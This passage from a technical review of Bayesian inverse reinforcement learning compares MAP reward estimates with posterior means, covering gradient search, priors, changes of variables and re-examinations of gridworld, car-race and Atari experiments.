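Computing ∇Q∗ means solving an MDP and inverting a matrix, and a plain gradient search would do both at every step. Choi and Kim's Algorithm 1 avoids much of this work by using the fact that ∇Q∗ is constant within an optimality region. It proceeds as follows:

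1. Choose an initial reward R, solve the MDP for an optimal policy π, and compute the matrix H_π that describes the optimality region of π. Store π and H_π in a list.
2. Take a gradient step from R to R_new.
3. Check whether H_π R_new ≤ 0. If so, π is still optimal, and the algorithm keeps the stored gradient of Q∗.
4. If not, check the other regions in the list. If one of them contains R_new, switch to its policy.
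5. If none does, solve the MDP for R_new, compute the new region and add it to the list.
6. Replace R by R_new and return to step 2, until a fixed number of iterations is complete.

H_π has one row for each state and action, and the corresponding entry of H_π R is Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), the amount the agent would gain by taking a once and then returning to π. The test in step 3 therefore checks that no single deviation from π increases the agent's return. In the flat, the starting policy keeps the agent in the kitchen. After the first gradient step, the entry for leaving the kitchen is 0.9(b − k) = 0.036. This is positive, so the test fails and the algorithm solves the MDP a second time. With the same step size, all later rewards lie in the balcony region, so the algorithm does not need to solve the MDP again.

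The stored matrix also gives the new Q-values, since Q∗ within a region is this matrix times the reward. The Boltzmann probabilities change at each step, so the algorithm must recompute the gradient of the posterior, but this takes only a few multiplications.

How much time caching saves depends on how often the search returns to a region it has already visited. An MDP has up to |A|^|S| deterministic policies, and large problems can have many small regions. H_π is also large. For a 24 by 24 grid with four actions, it has 2,304 rows and 2,304 columns. In their gridworld experiments, Choi and Kim found that caching made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

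### When the search finds the highest peak

Gradient ascent stops at any point from which every small step leads down. This is sure to be the highest point if the log posterior is concave. (Choi and Kim write that the posterior should be "convex", but a maximum requires the opposite curvature.)

The value-gap measure V̂_E(R) − V∗(R) meets this condition. V̂_E is linear in the reward and V∗ is convex, so the difference is concave. A Gaussian prior adds a strictly concave term, so there is exactly one peak. But the peak may lie on a kink. With an exact V̂_E, for example, it is at the zero reward, where all the optimality regions meet. Steps of a fixed size can then jump back and forth across a boundary, so they must shrink during the search.

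The Boltzmann likelihood is harder to maximize because its logarithm need not be concave. For each observation, the log likelihood is βQ∗(s, a) minus log Σ exp(βQ∗). Both terms are convex in the reward, the second because log-sum-exp is convex and increasing, so their difference can curve either way. Within a single optimality region, Q∗ is linear and the log likelihood is therefore concave. A Gaussian prior makes the log posterior strictly concave there, so each region contains at most one local maximum. In the flat, the posterior has only one peak across all regions, because the kinks in the two actions' Q-values cancel. The gap between the Q-values is ±0.9(b − k) everywhere, which is linear in the reward, so the log likelihood is concave everywhere.

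Gradient ascent can end at a lower peak when the posterior has more than one. Suppose a woman can stay at home for a reward of 0 or walk to a junction, where she turns left to a crowded market or right to an empty park. The market is worth θ to her and the park −θ, where θ measures how much she likes crowds. An observer sees her leave home but not which way she turns. Ignoring discounting, the Q-value of leaving is |θ|, which has a kink at zero. With β = 1 and a Gaussian prior with mean 0.1 and variance 1, the posterior has a peak at θ = 0.48 and another, 8 per cent lower, at θ = −0.32. A search that starts at any negative θ and takes small steps ends at the lower peak, and a learner using that estimate goes to the park. The posterior mean doesn't depend on a starting point. It is about 0.12, so a learner using it goes to the market.

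Choi and Kim accept that their method may find only a local maximum, but argue that such solutions still work well because they generally lie in the optimality region of a policy that fits the demonstrations. In the walk, however, both peaks fit what the observer saw but lead to opposite turns. Running the search from several starting points and keeping the best result reduces the risk of ending at the lower peak but does not remove it.

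In the 2015 hierarchical model, the likelihood depends on the product of the reward weights and β, so the joint log posterior is not concave in general, even within one region. Choi and Kim searched for its maximum with a general-purpose MATLAB optimiser, which set the step sizes automatically.

### Gaussian priors and quadratic programmes

The quadratic programme that Qiao and Beling solve for an optimal expert with a fully known policy avoids local maxima. It minimises

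½(R − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(R − μ)

over the expert's reward optimality region, within bounds on each reward. Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the Gaussian prior. The objective and the region are both convex, so every local solution is also a global one.

If μ lies outside the optimality region, the nearest point in the region lies on its edge. In the flat example, suppose the prior mean is k = 0.5 and b = 0, both rewards have variance 1, and the bounds are wide. The MAP estimate is then k = b = 0.25, which makes every policy optimal. The posterior mean for the same prior is about k = −0.23 and b = 0.73, which clearly favours the balcony. Qiao and Beling define the region with strict inequalities, which exclude the edge. No closest point then exists, so the learner has to require some positive margin.

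The programme also requires the expert's action in every state. For large problems with incomplete observations, Qiao and Beling use a separate Gaussian process for each action, a prior under which the rewards at any set of states are jointly Gaussian. The covariance between the rewards at two states depends on how similar the states' features are, so evidence about one state also informs the estimates for similar states.

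They record the observations as preferences. At each observed state, every action the expert chose is preferred to every action she did not. The likelihood of a preference for u over v is

Φ([Q(s, u) − Q(s, v)] / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is the probability that u still comes out ahead after independent noise with variance σ² has been added to both values. If the expert chose several actions in the same state, a further factor, exp(−½[Q(s, u) − Q(s, v)]²), favours rewards that make them equally good.

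The Q-values in these formulas are those of the observed policy, so they are linear in the reward. Since log Φ is concave, the log posterior is also concave for a given covariance and σ. The drawback is that the model evaluates every candidate reward using the expert's observed behaviour after the current step, even when a different policy would be optimal under that reward.

### The peak depends on the variables

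A probability density is probability per unit of some variable. Changing to a different variable multiplies the density by a factor that accounts for stretching, and the peak can move if this factor is not constant.

Choi and Kim's prior on β has density e^(−β), which is highest at β = 0. A programmer who wants to keep β positive might search over u = log β instead. In terms of u, the same distribution has density βe^(−β), which is highest at β = 1. The two searches could therefore return different estimates of β and of the reward, even though the prior is the same. The prior mean of β is 1 in both cases.

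Rewards and Q-values are related in a similar way. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduce ValueWalk, a method that samples Q-values instead of rewards. Solving an MDP to get from R to Q∗ is expensive, but the reverse step is a single multiplication, R = (I − γP̄)Q. The entries of P̄ are the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next when the agent always picks the action with the highest Q-value. The prior density becomes

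p_Q(Q) = p_R((I − γP̄)Q) · det(I − γP̄).

The determinant is constant as long as the optimal policy stays the same, so the highest point within each optimality region corresponds to the same reward in both descriptions. However, the relative heights of the regions change.

To see by how much, we can let the rewards in the flat depend on both the room and the action, so that any of the four policies can be the only optimal one.

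| Optimal policy | det(I − γP̄) |
|---|---|
| Stay in the current room | 0.01 |
| Go to the balcony and stay | 0.10 |
| Go to the kitchen and stay | 0.10 |
| Change rooms every hour | 0.19 |

Suppose the posterior density over rewards has a peak of height 1 in the "stay" region and a peak of height 0.5 in the "change rooms" region. The MAP estimate is then a reward for staying. If the same posterior is written as a density over Q-values, the heights become 0.01 and 0.095, so the MAP estimate is a reward for changing rooms, even though the probability of each region is unchanged.

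Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. That is plausible if most of the probability lies in regions with similar determinants. But a MAP estimate is more sensitive to the omission than a whole sample is, because a change in the relative heights of two peaks can move the estimate from one region to another.

The posterior mean of the reward is the same whether the sampler works with rewards or Q-values, provided the learner converts each sample to a reward before averaging. Averaging the Q-values first and then converting the result can give a different reward. So the mean also depends on a choice of variable, but Theorem 3 gives a reason to average rewards, since a policy's value is linear in them. For the MAP estimate, there is no comparable reason to maximize the density over rewards rather than the density over Q-values.

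Neu and Szepesvári address a related problem, which is that the search path depends on the choice of parameters. An ordinary gradient step changes when the designer rescales or mixes the features, so they use natural gradients, which measure the length of a step by how much it changes the policy. With very small steps, the search then passes through the same policies under any smooth, invertible change of parameters. They tested this on a 10 by 10 grid by mixing the features with a random matrix. The plain gradient method's error rose from 0.001 to 0.026, while the natural gradient method's error did not rise. However, their objective depends only on the policy, so changing the parameters does not move its optimum. A posterior density does change with the parameters, so natural gradients cannot keep its peak fixed.

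### Hidden steps and mistaken beliefs

Later researchers have extended the gradient search to problems with more unknowns. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* considers a robot that watches a person sort onions while passers-by sometimes block its camera. If Y is the visible part of a demonstration and Z the hidden part, the likelihood of Y sums over everything that may have happened out of sight:

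P(Y | R) = Σ_Z P(Y, Z | R).

The gradient of its logarithm is the average of the gradients for the possible complete demonstrations, weighted by each demonstration's probability given Y and the current reward. The method also sums over the person's true states and actions, because about 30 per cent of the camera's observations are wrong. With 144 states and 5 actions, four hidden steps allow about 270 billion combinations of states and actions, so the method first searches forwards and backwards from the visible steps to rule out most of them.

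After learning from 12 demonstrations, the robot sorted 50 artificial onions. Of the onions it put in the bin, 92 per cent were blemished, and it binned 77 per cent of all the blemished onions. The corresponding figures for an earlier method based on maximum entropy were 62 and 64 per cent. Neither method used a posterior mean, so the result does not show whether the MAP estimate or the posterior mean is better. The paper adopts Choi and Kim's caching, but its published algorithm stores the gradient of the whole posterior for each region. Only the gradient of Q∗ is constant within a region, so reusing the stored value would send the search in a slightly wrong direction.

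An expert may also be wrong about her environment. A driver may take the ring road because she likes it, or because she wrongly believes it is faster. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) estimates the reward and the transition probabilities together. It replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smooth version, which makes the Q-values differentiable. It also proves that the learner can compute their gradient by repeating one update, since each repetition multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

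Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to large continuous problems. They search for the reward and the expert's internal model of the environment, P̂, that together maximise the average of

log π(a | s) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

over the demonstrated transitions. The second term comes from the prior, and λ expresses how accurate the learner believes the expert's model to be. It is an unusual prior, because it depends on the demonstrations. When λ is large, P̂ has to match the environment wherever there are data. Elsewhere, the search pushes P̂ towards outcomes that are bad for the learner's policy, so the learner trains against pessimistic predictions in unfamiliar situations. Wei and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on simulated robots.

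Their smooth model also makes the reward easier to find. Its log probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), with V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a). If P̂ is accurate, discounting these terms and adding them along a long trajectory cancels the later values and leaves, on average, the expert's total discounted reward minus V at the starting state. The total reward is linear in R and V is convex in R, so this discounted log likelihood is concave. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood does not simplify this way, because log Σ_a exp(βQ∗) differs from the value V∗ inside Q∗.

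Concavity in the reward does not help directly when a neural network computes the reward, because the network's output is not linear in its weights. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) analyses this case for maximum likelihood, which is MAP estimation with a uniform prior. It approximates the network by a function that is linear in the weights, near their random initial values, and bounds the approximation error to establish when gradient search reaches a global optimum. The guarantee applies to networks with far more weights than the data require.

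## Simulations that compare the two estimates

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true reward and generates the demonstrations from it, so she can measure the reward loss and policy loss directly. Ramachandran and Amir ran the first simulations of Bayesian IRL in 2007, but they did not compute a MAP estimate. Choi and Kim compared the two estimates in 2011 and 2015. The MAP estimate usually led to better policies, which seems to contradict Theorem 3.

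### Random problems with imperfect experts

Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and drew each state's reward from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two experts acting in these MDPs. One used Q-learning, which estimates Q-values by trial and error, with a learning rate that kept its policy slightly short of optimal. The other maximised its expected reward over the next k steps, with k slightly below the MDP's horizon.

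To approximate the posterior mean, they used an MCMC algorithm called PolicyWalk, which moves between points on a grid of possible reward vectors. At each step it picks a neighbouring point at random and moves there with probability

min{1, P(new reward | D) / P(current reward | D)}.

The algorithm therefore always accepts a more probable reward and sometimes accepts a less probable one. In the long run, it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited rewards approaches the posterior mean. The algorithm also stores the current optimal policy and updates it only when a new reward makes some other action better.

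In Ramachandran and Amir's graphs, the posterior mean had a substantially lower reward loss and policy loss than Ng and Russell's algorithm. They do not state β, the amount of data or the number of runs.

Theorem 2 equates Ng and Russell's algorithm with MAP estimation, but it fails even in the flat with the kitchen and the balcony, so comparing the posterior mean with their algorithm does not compare it with a MAP estimate. The two methods also differ in more than the choice of estimate. Ng and Russell assume an expert who never makes mistakes, but both simulated experts made them. Their linear programmes tend to push rewards to the limits of the allowed range, which can raise the reward loss without affecting the policy.

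The results show that the posterior mean can work well with an inaccurate model. The learner used a uniform prior although the true rewards were Gaussian, and neither expert followed the Boltzmann model.

Ramachandran and Amir also checked the posterior itself on a problem with 16 states. They collected randomly generated rewards that had led the expert to produce the same trajectory, and plotted them beside PolicyWalk's samples for two of the states. The two sets of points looked very similar. Ramachandran and Amir then tried a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, on simulated adventure games in which a player looks for treasure in a dungeon. This prior gave a lower reward loss than independent uniform or Gaussian priors, but the test did not compare the two estimates.

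### The gridworlds of 2011

Choi and Kim used square grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 cells. The agent can move in four directions, but each move has a 0.3 probability of failing and taking it in a random direction. They divided each grid into square regions and gave every region its own reward weight, so larger regions mean fewer weights. They drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, which they describe as having "variance 0.1", and kept them between −1 and 1. The discount factor was 0.99. An optimal expert provided 10 trajectories of 50 steps, or 500 actions, and they averaged the results over 10 such data sets.

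The cleanest comparison is between two methods that share a prior and the Boltzmann likelihood. One, which Choi and Kim call BIRL, approximates the posterior mean by MCMC. The other, MAP-B, searches for the MAP estimate by gradient ascent. Choi and Kim ran both methods with two priors, a uniform distribution and the Gaussian distribution that had generated the weights.

| Prior | Grid | Weights | Reward loss, mean | Reward loss, MAP | Policy loss, mean | Policy loss, MAP |
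|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 24 × 24 | 36 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian | 24 × 24 | 144 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian | 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian | 32 × 32 | 256 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Uniform | 24 × 24 | 36 | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 24 × 24 | 144 | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Uniform | 32 × 32 | 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
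| Uniform | 32 × 32 | 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

With the Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate has the lower loss in all eight comparisons. With the uniform prior, the posterior mean has the lower reward loss at all four problem sizes and the lower policy loss at one of them. Choi and Kim's statement that MAP-B was "consistently better" than BIRL on both measures is therefore true only for the Gaussian prior. Across both priors, the MAP estimate has the lower policy loss in seven of eight comparisons.

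### Reward losses no better than a guess of zero

The reward losses under the Gaussian prior may look small because the true weights are themselves small, although Choi and Kim conclude that methods with the true prior found weights close to the true ones. If 0.1 is the standard deviation of the weights and not their variance, a vector of d true weights has an expected length of about 0.1√d. A learner who ignores the demonstrations and guesses that every weight is zero has the same expected reward loss.

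| Weights | Guess of zero, 0.1√d | Posterior mean | MAP estimate | Maximum margin planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 144 | 1.2 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| 256 | 1.6 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| 576 | 2.4 | not available | 2.40 | 2.38 |
| 1,024 | 3.2 | not available | 3.17 | 3.17 |

In the larger problems, the reported losses almost exactly match the losses from guessing zero for every weight. This match suggests that 0.1 is a standard deviation, and the alternative, that it is a variance, is hard to believe. With a variance of 0.1, the true weights would have lengths of about 7.6 and 10.1 in the two largest problems. Losses of 2.40 and 3.17 would then mean that the MAP search had recovered 90 per cent of the squared length of the weights from fewer observed actions than there were weights.

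Reward loss is a poor guide to behaviour. Maximum margin planning has about the same reward losses as the MAP estimate, but its policy losses lie between 8.87 and 16.32, far above those of either Bayesian method. Choi and Kim attribute its poor policies to the small amount of data.

The mean's lower reward loss under the uniform prior is not good evidence either. This prior allows weights about ten times the size of a typical true weight. As in the flat example, the MAP estimate tends towards the limits of the range, while averaging keeps the mean closer to the centre. An estimate closer to zero has a lower reward loss here even if it contains no information about which regions the expert prefers.

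Choi and Kim themselves stopped using this measure in 2015, because it "can yield meaningless results".

### The repeat in 2015

In their later experiments, Choi and Kim measured the policy loss averaged over all states. They again used gridworlds, but divided the cells into 2 by 2 regions and added a fifth action, staying put. They gave 30 per cent of the regions a reward drawn from the standard normal distribution and the rest a reward of zero. For a grid of n by n cells, the optimal expert provided 10n trajectories of 2n steps, which is 11,520 observed actions when n is 24. Both methods used a standard normal prior and a β of 1.

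The MAP estimate again led to lower policy losses than the posterior mean, both when the number of trajectories varied and when the grid size did. These results are averages over 20 runs and include standard errors, so they are better evidence than the 2011 table. However, the MCMC chain stopped after 20,000 iterations whether or not it had converged.

### Running times

The mean also took much longer to compute. When Choi and Kim timed both methods on the 24 by 24 grid in 2011, MCMC needed many more iterations, each of which required solving an MDP for a new reward. Their graphs cover about 80 seconds of computing time for 36 weights and 800 seconds for 144. The gap widened with the number of weights, and the table has no posterior mean for 576 or 1,024 weights. Caching made gradient ascent 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

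Michini and How (2012) confirm that the original sampler is slow, writing in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* that its inefficiencies "prohibit its use for even moderate problem sizes". Their version concentrates on states similar to those the expert visited, and converges substantially faster to solutions of the same quality.

Bajgar and colleagues measured the computing time per effective sample. Successive MCMC samples resemble each other, so a thousand of them may contain only as much information as a few independent draws. The effective sample size is that equivalent number of independent draws. PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds per effective sample on a grid of 9 states, 9 seconds with 36 states and 246 seconds with 144. It is slow because it proposes random jumps; it rejects most of the large ones, and the small ones produce nearly identical samples.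 When Bajgar and colleagues used the gradient of the posterior to propose better jumps, the time per effective sample at 144 states fell to 18 seconds. Much of the computing time needed to estimate the posterior mean in 2011 was therefore due to the choice of sampler.

### The apparent clash with the proofs

Suppose a researcher draws many true rewards from the prior, draws demonstrations for each one from the likelihood, and gives the demonstrations to a learning algorithm that uses the same prior and likelihood. Among the cases with the same demonstrations D, the true rewards follow the posterior P(R | D). By Theorem 3, the policy for the exact posterior mean has the highest expected return for each D, and therefore also the highest average over all D. The policy for the MAP estimate can match that average but not exceed it.

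The same argument applies to the squared error in the reward. Choi and Kim report the average unsquared distance, which the posterior mean does not exactly minimise. With dozens of weights this should make little difference, because the length of a vector of many independent errors varies little from one case to the next.

The simulations with the Gaussian prior must therefore depart from these conditions, or the average over 10 data sets must be misleading. The sampler may not have reached the exact mean, the likelihood may have been wrong, or there may have been too few data sets.

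#### An inexact posterior mean

A learner who averages too few samples adds random errors to the estimate. Let v be the total variance of the posterior. If the model is right, the exact mean has an expected squared error of v. The average of n independent samples has an additional variance of v/n, so its expected squared error is

v(1 + 1/n).

Under the Gaussian prior, the mean's reward loss in the 2011 table is 4 to 6 per cent higher than the MAP estimate's. If the MAP estimate was about as accurate as the exact mean, averaging between 9 and 14 independent samples would produce a gap of this size. Timings also suggest a small number of samples. At the speeds that Bajgar and colleagues measured, 80 seconds would give about 9 effective samples with 36 rewards, and 800 seconds would give about 3 with 144. However, the machines and problems were different, and the chains used for the table may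 have run for longer than the graphs show.

The 2015 limit of 20,000 iterations also looks low. The 24 by 24 grid had 144 weights. If the sampler changes one weight at a time, as PolicyWalk does, each weight gets about 139 proposed changes. Even if the sampler accepted all of them, a weight would typically end up only about 12 steps from its starting value, because steps up and down largely cancel.

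Such errors can worsen the policy more than the reward loss. The optimal policy favors regions with high estimated rewards, and when there are many regions, one that the expert never visited may get a high estimate by chance. Gradient ascent avoids this problem because the prior pulls a region's weight towards zero when the demonstrations provide little information about it.

The evidence from the uniform prior is less certain. The mean's reward loss there amounts to an error of about 0.5 per weight. A single random draw from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1 would give an error of about 0.59, and an average of many draws only about 0.1. The reported values are therefore close to what a chain that had hardly moved would produce, but informative demonstrations could also push the exact mean far from zero under such a wide prior.

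#### An optimal expert in a model of mistakes

Choi and Kim's experts always chose optimal actions, while the Boltzmann likelihood assumes that they sometimes err. The mismatch may have been large. If 0.1 is the standard deviation of the weights, the best region in a small grid is typically worth 0.2 or 0.3 per step, so an action that delays arrival by a step costs about 0.25. Suppose the best action beats each of the other three by that amount. If β was 1, as in the 2015 experiments, the modelled expert chose it with probability

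1 / (1 + 3exp(−0.25)) = 0.30,

compared with 0.25 for an expert who acts at random.

When the likelihood is wrong, even an exact posterior mean can do worse than the MAP estimate on average. In the five-state chain with a uniform prior, a β of 1 and one demonstration per state, the posterior mean's policy is worse than the expert's for every reward in the reward optimality region, except for ties on the boundary. The MAP estimate's policy does as well as the expert's under all of these rewards.

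The gridworlds show signs of the same problem. In the smaller ones, where there is more evidence per weight, both estimates have a higher reward loss than a guess of zero. If the model were correct, the evidence should on average make the posterior mean more accurate than that guess. A learner that expects frequent mistakes needs large rewards to explain flawless behaviour, so it may overestimate the size of the true weights.

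Choi and Kim also tested experts who picked at random among all actions whose Q-values were within ε of the best. With β fixed at 1, the policy loss of the MAP estimate first fell and then rose as ε increased. They suggest that the loss was lowest where the expert was about as unreliable as β = 1 implies. A mismatch between β and the expert's reliability therefore hurts the MAP estimate too. They did not include the posterior mean in this test, although experts near that minimum would have tested it more fairly.

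#### Few data sets

The 2011 table has no standard errors, and some of its entries seem to be due to chance. Under the Gaussian prior, the posterior mean's policy loss is 2.21 with 36 weights but only 0.54 with 144, although the problem with 144 weights should be harder. Maximum entropy IRL has a policy loss of 0.33 with 36 weights, without using the true prior. The posterior mean also does worse with the true prior than with the uniform one at 36 and 64 weights.

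One bad run could produce such a result. If nine data sets had a policy loss of 0.16 and the tenth had a loss of about 21, the average would be 2.21. One bad run could also explain the only case in which the posterior mean had the lower policy loss. The MAP estimate's average there was 1.63, which could come from nine losses of 0.35 and one of about 13.

Chance is a weaker explanation for the overall pattern. If the two methods were equally good and the four policy comparisons under the Gaussian prior were independent, there would still be a 1/8 probability that one method would win all four. But the MAP estimate did better again in the 2015 study, which had twice as many runs. An inexact mean and a wrong likelihood are more likely explanations, and both probably contributed, since both studies combined a slow sampler with an optimal expert.

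A simple experiment could separate the possible causes of the MAP estimate's advantage. A researcher would draw the true rewards from the learner's prior, generate demonstrations from a Boltzmann expert with a known β, and run the sampler for longer and longer. Any lasting advantage of the MAP estimate would then have to come from errors in the sampler, because the theorem rules out every other cause. The researcher could then replace the expert with an optimal one and measure how much the posterior mean's policy loss increases. Neither of Choi and Kim's papers includes this check.

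### The car race

Choi and Kim's second experiment in 2011 simulates a car driving around a small track. The reward has only five weights, so sampling should be easier than in the gridworlds. The weights are for reaching a goal, leaving the track, and driving on the track at zero, low or high speed. At each step, the car can speed up or slow down in one direction or keep its velocity. Its actions succeed with probability 0.9 at low speed and 0.6 at high speed. Each of the MDP's 3,150 states specifies the car's location and velocity.

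The simulations used two experts. The fast expert values the goal at 1 and high speed at 0.1. The slow expert values the goal at 1, low speed at 0.1 and leaving the track at −0.1. The priors were Gaussian with variance 1, with a mean of 1 for the goal and 0 for everything else. There were 10 data sets of 5 trajectories each. The average results for the fast expert were as follows:

| | Fast expert | Posterior mean | MAP estimate |
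|---|---|---|---|
| Weight: goal | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Weight: off the track | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Weight: zero speed | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Weight: low speed | 0.00 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Weight: high speed | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Steps to the goal | 20.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Steps at high speed on the track | 12.4 | 22.2 | 16.0 |

Both estimates give too much weight to high speed, and both cars take longer than the expert to reach the goal. The car using the posterior mean takes 8.2 steps longer than the one using the MAP estimate, which Choi and Kim report as significant at the 95 per cent level. They attribute the difference to the ratio of the weight for high speed to the weight for the goal. This ratio is 0.1 for the expert, 0.33 for the mean and 0.29 for the MAP estimate, so the mean gives more reward for continued racing, relative to reaching the goal, than the MAP estimate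 does.

The difference in behaviour is surprisingly large for such similar weights. The distance from the true weights, calculated from the averages in the table, is 0.33 for the mean and 0.30 for the MAP estimate. The number of steps also varied much more between data sets for the mean, with a reported spread of 6.4 steps compared with 1.9 for the MAP estimate. Perhaps some of the posterior-mean rewards crossed a boundary beyond which a longer drive was optimal.

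However, the choice of experts favours the MAP estimate. The prior peaks at a goal weight of 1 and all other weights at 0, which is only 0.1 away from the fast expert's weights. Weights drawn from this prior would fall that close to its peak about once in two million draws, so such an expert contributes very little to the average in Theorem 3. The Gaussian version of the five-state chain has the same bias.

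The slow expert's weights are also close to the peak, at a distance of 0.14. For this expert, both methods found weights similar to the true ones and recovered the policy.

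## Later tests with better posteriors and larger problems

Choi and Kim compared the two estimates using a slow sampler, and their likelihood allowed for mistakes that their experts never made. Two later lines of work avoid some of these problems. Bayesian REX, a method from 2019 and 2020, draws samples fast enough for video games, and its developers trained policies on both estimates. A 2026 study uses a reliable sampler and experts who follow the Boltzmann model, but reports no policy for the MAP estimate.

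### Learning from ranked demonstrations

With the Boltzmann likelihood, a sampler that works with rewards has to solve an MDP for each new one. For an Atari game played from screen images, this takes more than ten hours of training per sample, according to Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*. Bayesian REX avoids the problem by using a different kind of evidence. The learner receives pairs of demonstrations and knows which one in each pair is better. If τ_j is better than τ_i in each pair, the likelihood is

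P(D | R) = Π exp(βR(τ_j)) / [exp(βR(τ_i)) + exp(βR(τ_j))],

where R(τ) is the undiscounted sum of the rewards along trajectory τ. Here β measures how far the learner trusts the rankings.

Suppose the woman in the flat prefers an afternoon with three hours on the balcony and one in the kitchen to an afternoon with the hours reversed. The total rewards differ by 2(b − k), so the likelihood of this preference is 1/(1 + exp(−2β(b − k))), which is 88 per cent when β = 1 and b − k = 1. The learner can calculate this likelihood without knowing which policy is optimal, or even how the flat is laid out.

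A neural network first compresses the screen images into about 64 features, and the reward is a sum of these features with weights w. The sampler changes only w. It adds up the features of each demonstration once, so it can then evaluate a new reward with a few multiplications. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop.

This likelihood also has a simpler shape than the Boltzmann likelihood because its logarithm is concave in w, so a gradient search over unrestricted weights could not get stuck on a lower peak. Bayesian REX loses this guarantee because it fixes the length of the weight vector, and vectors of a fixed length do not form a convex set. The fixed length does help the posterior mean by stopping candidates with large weights from dominating the average.

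### Scores on five Atari games

Brown and Niekum trained policies on the posterior mean and on the MAP reward for five games. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with better features. Both studies used the same 12 demonstrations per game, ranked by their true scores, and hid the score from the learner. The table gives the average true score over 30 games.

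| Game | Best demonstration | Mean, 2019 | MAP, 2019 | Mean, 2020 | MAP, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 879 | 1,843 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 393 | 420 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 450 | 570 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 967 | 571 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,438 | 1,440 | 1,119 | 961 |

In the 2019 results, the MAP reward led to a higher score than the posterior mean in four of the five games, although the two scores were almost equal in Space Invaders. In the 2020 results, the posterior mean was ahead in three. The 2020 columns follow the paper's main table, but two tables in its appendix give the same ten scores with the labels "mean" and "MAP" swapped. If the appendix labels are correct, the MAP reward was ahead in three games instead.

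The main table is more likely to be right. The appendix also reports separate evaluation runs for some of the trained policies, and these agree with the main table in the three games where the scores differ most. In Enduro, for example, the policy labelled "mean" scored 497 and the one labelled "MAP" scored 134. But the accompanying text describes the MAP policy as better, so the labels may already have been wrong when Brown and colleagues did these runs.

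Theorem 3 gives a further clue about the labels, because it implies that a policy trained on the mean reward should have a high expected return under the posterior. In Enduro, the policy labelled "mean" has an expected return of 1,207 under the posterior, and the other has 395. If the labels were swapped, the policy trained on the mean reward would have only about a third of the other policy's return under that same reward.

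Only two of the 2020 differences are large compared with the variation between plays of the same game. The gap is 353 points in Enduro, with a standard error of about 17, and 129 points in Seaquest, with a standard error of about 10. The other three gaps are at most 1.4 standard errors. These errors measure how much a trained policy's score varies from one play to the next. They do not measure how much retraining the policy would change the result, and neither paper reports the number of training runs.

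There is reason to think it could change a lot. In 2019 the MAP reward won in Enduro and the mean won in Seaquest. Under either reading of the 2020 labels, one of these two results reversed. The features also mattered more than the choice of estimate. When Brown and colleagues trained the features on the rankings alone, both estimates scored more than 470 in Enduro. When they instead trained the features only on other tasks, such as predicting the next image, both scored 0.

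The "MAP" reward may also have been far from the true peak. Researchers who use a sampler usually take the most probable reward the chain visited as the MAP estimate. If the posterior were Gaussian in 64 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a typical sample would be about 8 units from the peak. Even the closest of 10,000 independent samples would be more than 5 units away.

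### Policies that fall short of the optimum

Theorem 3 concerns the optimal policy for the mean reward, but in a video game the learner has to find a policy by trial and error, and training may end with one much worse than the optimal policy. Brown and Niekum's results for Breakout show how large this gap can be.

| Policy in Breakout, 2019 | Expected return under the posterior | True score | Steps per game |
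|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the mean reward | 88 | 393 | 3,250 |
| Trained on the MAP reward | 2,030 | 420 | 29,761 |
| Never releases the ball | 6,256 | 0 | 99,994 |

The MAP policy's expected return is 23 times that of the policy trained on the mean reward, and a player who never releases the ball gets an even higher return. This could not happen if training had found the optimal policy for the mean reward. Brown and Niekum suspect that the learned rewards are slightly positive at every step, so a long game earns a high return even when nothing happens. The returns in the table are undiscounted, but training may also have discounted later rewards, which would weaken the incentive to prolong the game.

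The mean policy's good score in Breakout is therefore not evidence for the posterior mean, nor is the MAP policy's slightly higher score evidence for the MAP estimate. Both scores depend on a posterior that rewards inactivity and on a training procedure that did not fully exploit it. A learner who maximised the undiscounted mean reward perfectly would earn at least as much of it as the player who never releases the ball, perhaps by a similar trick.

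### Small problems with a suitable β

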